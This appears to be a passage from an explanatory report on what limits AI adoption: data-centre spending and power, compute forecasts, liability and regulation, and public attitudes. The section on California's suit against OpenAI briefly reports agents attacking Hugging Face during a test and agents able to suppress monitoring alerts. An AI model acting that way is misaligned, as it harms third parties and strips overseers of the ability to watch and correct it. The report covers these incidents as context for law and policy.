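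Companies have so far found the money to keep expanding. Capital spending by the largest data-centre builders has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the companies have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, whose willingness to invest can change in much less time than it takes to build a power station.

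### Local opposition and electricity bills

People who live near a planned data centre often object to its noise, water use and effect on their electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. At $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, the $162 billion total would represent about 5 gigawatts. The true capacity could be several times higher, because developers often leave the chips out of a project's announced cost. Many of these projects were only delayed, though, and developers can build some of the others elsewhere.

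A temporary ban in one town mainly changes where a developer builds. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering new data centres for a year, but a company could still apply in the next county. Limits on a whole grid are harder to avoid. From 2021, Ireland's electricity regulator and grid operator effectively stopped new data centres from connecting around Dublin. By 2024, data centres used about a fifth of the country's electricity.

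The dispute over bills is partly about who pays for new power stations. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to guarantee their availability. In its auction for the year starting in June 2025, the price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to existing and expected data centres. But more demand does not always raise bills, because it spreads the fixed cost of the grid over more customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more.

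Opposition to data centers has had no visible effect so far on the world's total AI computing capacity. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew sixfold in 2023, but that year was exceptional because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out. The effect of sites rejected in 2025 would appear mainly from 2027, when they would have opened.

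### A shortage now and a possible glut later

The shortage has already affected customers. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026, Anthropic had reduced usage limits at peak hours and encouraged people to work at quieter times. Epoch AI also reports that prices for high-bandwidth memory spiked early in the year, and in October Downing reported that the wider memory shortage was getting worse.

Demand also seemed to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been rising about tenfold a year, while inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Token counts measure the shortage poorly because they mix large models with small ones, which need far less hardware. Supply has since grown faster than the May estimate. In November, Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips,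 had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

When the best models are scarce, ordinary users can still use smaller ones, which soon match what last year's best could do. Programmers and other heavy users pay for the newest models. Firms that want agents to do long, complicated jobs have less choice, because those jobs need both the best models and the most memory.

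Li and Bye also see a risk of too much capacity. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but customers would have to spend at least $2.6 trillion to use a fifth of the planned capacity at current prices. Prices could fall until customers used it all, but then the builders might not recover their costs and would probably order fewer chips.

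### How far electricity could slow growth by 2030

Forecasts usually measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, a popular Nvidia chip from 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world would have 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. In January 2026, there were over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The stock had tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of those were new. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to just over 100 million, close to the forecast.

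If the world's AI compute kept tripling each year until 2030, it would need far more electricity than most forecasters expect to be available. The AI chips in use in January 2026 drew over 10 gigawatts, so their data centres needed about 20. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so tripling compute would multiply power needs by 3/1.4, or about 2.1, each year. At that rate, data centres would need about 92 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

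The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the world's largest data centres to reach only 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's range for 2030 was 62 to 108 gigawatts. Both forecasts include non-AI work, such as storing files and running websites. Unless they are much too low, AI compute will grow far more slowly after 2027.

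If the forecasts are right, AI will have 60 gigawatts of power at the end of 2030, three times what it had five years earlier. Chips that improve by 40% a year would by then do about 5.4 times as much computing per watt, so AI compute would have grown about 16-fold, compared with 243-fold if it had tripled every year. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that a shortage of energy or data will slow AI progress before 2030.

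Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to limit AI much more, partly because they based AI's needs on the human brain. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. If the brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second, the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, all of OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about one person. Even if the brain performs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hardware could do the work of about 100,000 people, some 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate based on tokens. Comparisons with the brain therefore seem a poor guide to how much hardware AI needs for the tasks it can already do, though AI that could learn a job as people do might need much more.

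Sixteenfold growth in compute would still allow a very large AI workforce. The world would then have nearly twice as much as it would at the end of 2027 if the stock tripled in both 2026 and 2027. By Li and Bye's method, that much compute could run enough copies of today's best models to match the hours of 250 million to 1.2 billion full-time workers, even without better software. Developers who wanted to keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year would run short of it much sooner.

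## How do law and liability hold back autonomous AI?

Law delays autonomous AI most in medicine, therapy and other licensed work, where AI may need a regulator's approval or a licensed person's name on each decision. Most office work needs neither, and firms keep people checking the AI's work mainly because it makes mistakes that the firm has to pay for. The EU's human-oversight rule for high-risk AI can't have caused much delay yet, because lawmakers postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027.

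### Four ways the law can require a person

| Mechanism | When it applies | Example | Can AI act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Before a product goes on sale | Software that diagnoses eye disease | Yes, for the approved use |
| Licensing | Before anyone does the work | Prescribing drugs | Only if the state changes or waives the rule |
| Human oversight | While the system is running | AI that ranks job applicants in the EU | Partly, because a person must be able to step in |
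| Liability | After harm | A chatbot that gives a customer false information | Yes, at its owner's risk |

Most software that diagnoses disease needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 patients in primary-care clinics. It caught 87% of those who had the disease and cleared about 91% of those who did not. Authorisation can therefore permit full autonomy, but only for the narrow use the company tested. A general model that answers any medical question has no fixed use, so it is unclear what a trial would have to show.

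Licensing rules are harder for AI to satisfy because they depend on who does the work, not on how well it is done. State and federal rules generally restrict prescribing to licensed medical professionals (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), so even software that never made a mistake would need a waiver to prescribe. AI can draft a court filing, but a lawyer must sign it and take responsibility for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

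### What the EU's oversight rule requires

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also help that person guard against automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

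In most cases the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let a system decide thousands of loan applications while its staff monitored the results and reversed the bad ones. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. How much the general rule restricts autonomy will depend on what regulators accept as effective oversight. An employee responsible for 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a file.

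| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

EU lawmakers adopted the postponement on May 29, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. Regulators presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows an official standard, but the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

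EU banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, though from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not fix this.

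The postponement also means that Article 14 does not yet oblige any firm to keep a person in charge, though some may be preparing for it. However, EU data-protection law has since 2018 restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, such as refusing someone a loan.

### What a signature is worth

Liability doesn't forbid anything, but it can keep a person involved in work that AI does better than people. Suppose a firm uses AI to review contracts, and a missed clause costs it $2 million. A lawyer can check each review in 15 minutes for $50 and would catch 80% of such mistakes. The check is worth paying for if

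chance of a costly mistake × share the lawyer catches × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

| AI's rate of costly mistakes | Expected loss prevented per contract | Cost of the check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $800 | $50 | Keep the lawyer |
| 1 in 20,000 | $80 | $50 | Keep the lawyer |
| 1 in 200,000 | $8 | $50 | Drop the check |

The break-even point is one mistake in 32,000 contracts. If a lawyer working alone would miss such a clause once in 1,000 contracts, an AI 20 times more reliable would miss one in 20,000 and still need checking. Proving that an AI has passed this point is also hard. The firm would need about 96,000 contracts without a costly mistake to be 95% confident, by the formula used for fatal crashes in driverless cars.

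Insurance can make the lawyer's signature valuable even if the lawyer catches no mistakes. Suppose the firm's policy covers all but the first $50,000 of a loss if a lawyer has signed the review, and nothing otherwise. If one contract in 20,000 contains a mistake, and the signature saves the firm $1.95 million each time, it is worth $97.50 a contract, nearly twice what the lawyer costs. The client is no safer, because the same number of mistakes gets through. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the lawyer's position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

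A small company has less reason to be careful. If a start-up has only $500,000 to lose, the lawyer's check prevents an expected loss of $20 per contract at the same error rate, so the start-up saves money by dropping the check. Liability therefore slows large, established firms more than new ones, unless the law requires every firm to carry insurance.

### How courts and insurers treat AI's mistakes

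Courts have so far treated AI as a tool of the company that uses it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to an AI agent that signed a bad contract.

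The company that supplies the AI may be liable too. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and in 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective AI system can then claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

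Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes the loss at every firm, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the faulty update happens.

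In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI losses from their policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Munich Re, by contrast, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for chatbots' errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. If such cover becomes more common, it could speed up adoption, because a firm that can insure an unsupervised agent has less need for a person to sign off on its work.

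### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

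OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and its stronger safeguards. The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that expects its disclosures to be used against it in court may disclose less, which would be bad for safety.

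The suit matters for autonomy because a win for California would mean that a developer can be liable for how it trains and tests a model, even before anyone buys it, because the agents were taking a test and no customer was using them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That claim will be easier to make against the next company, since every developer now knows such an attack can happen.

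Most other state cases concern chatbots' effects on their users. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice. Florida filed its case in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit includes a strict liability claim, which would not require the state to prove carelessness.

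### Where Utah opened the way

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle prescription renewals. A patient answers questions from a chatbot made by Doctronic. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and no controlled substances.

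Utah could do this because a 2024 law created an Office of AI Policy that can work with the relevant regulator to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. Federal law was a possible obstacle, but the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every prescription the AI renews, although news reports described it as working without a doctor. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may send renewals straight to a pharmacist only in the second phase. A group of drugs reaches that phase after 250 prescriptions, if the results are good enough and the office agrees. Doctronic will then check a 10% sample. The later sampling matters a great deal, because even 250 renewals with no harmful mistakes would show only that the rate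 of such mistakes is probably below 1.2%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the AI referred a case to a doctor, reviewers thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. The AI was therefore too cautious in about 9% of all requests and possibly too lenient in about 6%. Most of the possibly lenient decisions look harmless, since a second doctor usually agreed with the AI. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

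The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the trial, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The warning applies to easy renewals as much as to AI, and a high rate of agreement between the AI and doctors does not address it. The state refused the next day. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked in June for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

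Supporters argue that the current system also harms patients. Utah has since approved a second company to use AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Whether AI renewals help them is unknown. In the spring, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. The office plans to measure benefits later.

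Utah waived a rule about who may renew prescriptions, but it did not remove liability. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even if no doctor has looked at it. Patients can still sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance for AI or insure themselves. The insurance rule addresses start-ups that have little to lose if sued.

### Where Illinois closed it

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its law, a licensed therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions, according to the National Law Review. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. By November 2026, seven states had such bans: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

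Supporters of these bans worry that a chatbot may encourage a suicidal or delusional person, and that it has no licence that can be revoked if it does. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, is sceptical of the law and sums up its message as "humans only need apply for therapy jobs". The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* notes that people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot. The ban may therefore stop companies from selling products designed and tested for therapy, while people continue to use products that were not designed or tested for it.

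By contrast, a 2025 Utah law lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and limit what they do with personal information. The same product can therefore be legal in one state and banned in another, regardless of how good it is.

### Bills to stop AI and bills to clear its way

The most restrictive proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

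The main argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control such a system, so waiting for it to cause harm would be too late. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This is a serious problem with the precursor list, because a law meant to prevent a future danger could also remove useful tools. A ban in one country would also leave others free to continue. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block individual models avoids the first problem but not the second.

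Opponents of AI regulation have focused on blocking state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also asked officials to draft a bill that would.

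The case for a single national rule is that different state laws make it expensive to sell the same product everywhere. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as "increasingly fragmented". Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and nine of these laws take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that the laws share several aims, such as protecting children and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but differ in which products they cover and what they require. A small company may stay out of some states because, unlike a large one, it can't afford a lawyer for each.

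The California Attorney General's Office replies that AI changes quickly and that states can respond faster than Congress. The federal ban would have removed state laws without replacing them, leaving many harms with no specific rule. States also learn from each other's experiments, and a federal law that blocked Illinois's ban might have been worded broadly enough to block Utah's chatbot law too.

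Some proposals would relax federal rules instead. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers apply for waivers lasting up to ten years in total, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It resembles Utah's scheme but allows much more time.

### How much delay law causes

Surveys suggest that law is a minor obstacle for most firms. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a Census Bureau study by Bonney and colleagues, found that most surveyed American firms with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their business. But firms may not know which laws would affect them until they try something ambitious, so these answers are better evidence about light use than about autonomous agents.

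Comparisons within the EU support the same conclusion. In 2025, Eurostat found that 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 5% in Romania, although the AI Act covers both countries. Differences in wealth, skills and the mix of industries must matter far more than the Act does.

The gap between American and European launches roughly measures how long the law delays consumer products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about four months after the United States in 2023. Anthropic's Claude app took about ten months, and Meta's assistant about eighteen. Privacy law caused much of the delay for Bard and Meta's assistant, though companies also had to add languages and may have put bigger markets first. In the meantime, someone in France could often use a rival product.

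The law delays autonomous AI in licensed work by years, and perhaps indefinitely. A hospital in a state without a waiver cannot let AI renew a prescription alone, regardless of the results in Utah. Law will also matter more as AI improves. An agent that needs constant checking would have a supervisor anyway, so requiring one by law adds little cost. Once the agent can work alone, the legal requirement is the only reason to pay the supervisor.

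Clear rules can also speed adoption. Suppose a company could earn $2 million from an AI tool, but complying with a future rule will cost either $0.5 million or $4 million, with equal odds. The company will learn which in a year, and withdrawing the tool once customers depend on it would be expensive. Launching now would lose $0.25 million on average, so the company waits. If regulators settled today on a rule that cost $1.5 million, the company would launch now and make $0.5 million, even though that rule costs three times as much as the lenient one.

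Utah's officials make this argument for their own scheme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* credits the state with giving companies "the certainty necessary" to develop products. The EU's missing standards also support the argument, since companies could not be sure how to comply. But clarity helps only if companies have a way to comply. Illinois's ban is clear, but developers of therapy chatbots have to go elsewhere.

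Even Utah's certainty is temporary. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice, for up to 12 months each time, so Doctronic's agreement must end by October 2028. After that, AI can renew prescriptions in Utah only if the state has permanently changed its rules.

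## Do people accept AI in place of human judgment and labour?

Many people distrust AI and use it anyway. In 2026, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, yet about two-thirds had used a chatbot in the past week. Distrust seems more often to make people check AI's answers than avoid using it, so it delays full autonomy more than it delays ordinary use. Organised workers have won firmer limits on automation, but only in a few industries.

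"Cultural acceptance" can refer to how people feel about AI in general, whether they will rely on it for a particular decision, or whether they organise to keep it out. The same person can accept AI in one sense and not in another. A nurse might worry about AI, ask a chatbot about a rash, and vote for a contract that limits AI at their hospital.

### What the polls find

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults. Asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

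| Share of American adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned, all adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More concerned, under 30 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More excited, all adults | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| More excited, under 30 | 25% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 14% | 11% |

Among adults as a whole, nearly all the rise in worry about AI came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Young adults have grown much more worried since 2024, perhaps partly out of concern about jobs. In June, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier.

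In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

Opinion of AI varies widely between countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covered 25 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In the median country, 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI and 16% were mainly excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea.

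Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found more enthusiasm. Ipsos asked people in separate questions whether products and services using AI made them excited or nervous, so the same person could agree with both.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

The two polls differ partly because Ipsos counts someone who is both excited and nervous in both columns, while Pew puts that person in its "equally" group. Ipsos also polls online, so its respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the population. Pew interviewed people face to face in many of those countries, so its results are a better guide to whole populations.

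### Experts and the public

Experts are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. In LEAP's spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Most experts (58.3%) thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. But about two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

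The gap is wider between the public and people who build AI. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. Among staff, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up 75% of their own working time by 2030, while employed adults expected 28%.

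The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But their experience of using AI differed. Among people who used it at work, 59% of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the adults. If AI became as useful in other jobs as it is at Anthropic, the public might share the staff's expectations quite quickly. They would not necessarily like AI any better, since they would also expect to lose more jobs to it.

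### Why people abandon a model that beats them

Reliance on AI for a particular decision is easier to study in experiments than in polls. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, three of which asked participants to use application details to predict how well business students would do. Each participant first saw predictions from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and then chose whether their own reward would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's.

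The model was more accurate than the person, but participants who had seen it at work were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had watched it do better. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) suggested that one reason people choose a human forecaster over a more accurate model is that they care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss than between a bad forecast and a worse one. Suppose a model is always wrong by 10 points, while a person is exactly right three times in ten and wrong by 20 points the other seven. The person's average error is 14 points, so the model is more accurate on average. But only the person is ever exactly right, and someone who values that enough will choose the person.

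Giving people a little control makes them more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that many more participants chose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that it made little difference how much they could adjust them. An employer might therefore overcome much of its staff's reluctance to use an AI agent by letting them change its output within narrow limits, though the agent would then not be fully autonomous.

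Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise. They measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice they received when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, and 30% when they attributed the same number to other people. Someone who first guessed 160 pounds, received advice of 180 and settled on 170 would have moved 50% of the way.

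These findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to use the model if they had not seen it work. Appreciation for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgment. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. This matters for adoption because experienced professionals often decide whether their organisation uses a tool.

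*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and do not think the task requires attention to them as an individual. People are therefore relatively happy for AI to detect fraud but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Better models should meet the first condition more often. The second may also become less of an obstacle, because a chatbot can respond to a user's particular circumstances, which many of the older systems in these studies could not do.

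### Do attitudes delay use?

General worry about AI is high in the United States, but it has not stopped use from growing. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that the share of adults who had used a chatbot in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. In the same survey, 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Daily use is much less common, but it nearly doubled in two years, from 6% to 11% (AP-NORC, 2026).

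More than a billion people now use AI, but use is still low in much of Asia and Latin America, where enthusiasm is highest. Income and internet access seem to affect use more than attitudes do.

Some people ask AI for financial advice even though few trust it highly. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which only 3% of American adults trusted AI "a great deal" to help manage money, yet about a fifth of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had asked AI. About eight in ten adults had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but only a third of advice-seekers had gone to one. Advisers cost money and take time to see, so people often turn to a source they trust less.

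Distrust affects how people use chatbots. Rainie and Anderson found that 66% of chatbot users checked answers against other sources and 51% had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly. These users accept AI as an adviser but still make the decision themselves. Letting an agent spend their savings without asking them is a much larger step, and few polls have covered it.

Driverless cars require people to give up control completely. In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in one and 13% would trust one. There are about 240 million licensed drivers, so that 13% is about 31 million people. If each took one ride a month, they would take about 7 million rides a week, some 14 times as many as Waymo provides. Many of them live where Waymo does not operate, but fear is unlikely to be the main limit on such a small service.

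Fear also appears to fade with experience. By 2025, the research firm J.D. Power had found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in fully self-driving cars, compared with 20% of the general public. The gap exaggerates the effect of riding, because confident people are more likely to book a ride. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by questioning 300 students before and after a ride in an automated car, and found that they trusted it more afterwards. The ride was on a test track, which is less daunting than city traffic.

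Opinion has also changed in San Francisco, where support for robotaxis rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group. The polls included people who had never taken a ride, so seeing the cars every day may be enough to change some minds, although Waymo's safety record and the departure of its rival Cruise could also have helped.

Attitudes can cause longer delays when they influence politicians. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. The decision also affected New Yorkers who would have been happy to ride in one. Opponents of data centres have similarly delayed projects that would provide services many of their neighbours use.

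### Avoiding AI at work, or hiding it

Employees can also slow adoption. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks at which they rated it most capable, such as research and data analysis. Willingness to use AI rose with its perceived ability, so better models may reduce this reluctance.

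*Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a disagreement stopped one software team at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 from experimenting with AI. The team had written its own guidelines, but one developer used AI throughout the job and another distrusted it. After a fault in a live product was linked to AI-generated code, the sceptic began scrutinising the enthusiast's work, and other colleagues became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast eventually stopped promoting AI, and although the team had agreed on several experiments worth trying, it carried out none of them.

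The company had picked out this one team as an example of failed adoption, so the case does not show how common such disputes are. AI use also varied widely across the company. In one editorial unit, 92% of respondents used AI and 56% used it daily, compared with 59% and 18% in another. Moe and colleagues attribute the difference to both the kind of material each unit produces and its culture.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of workers who used AI had hidden it or presented its output as their own. They may have good reason to, because in experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), people judged workers who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help.

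When employees use AI secretly, executives may underestimate how much their firm already uses it. Secrecy also slows the reorganisation that produces larger gains, because a firm cannot redesign a job around a method that its staff conceal. Employees have little incentive to share a shortcut if they think someone will lose a job as a result, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms.

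### What unions have won

The strictest limits on automation are in the contract of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The union went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified the contract in February 2025. The contract bars fully automated equipment and lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing on staffing with the union. Even a perfectly reliable machine therefore cannot work unattended at those ports while the contract is in force. It lasts until September 30, 2030, which covers almost all of the period in which some forecasters expect human-level AI.

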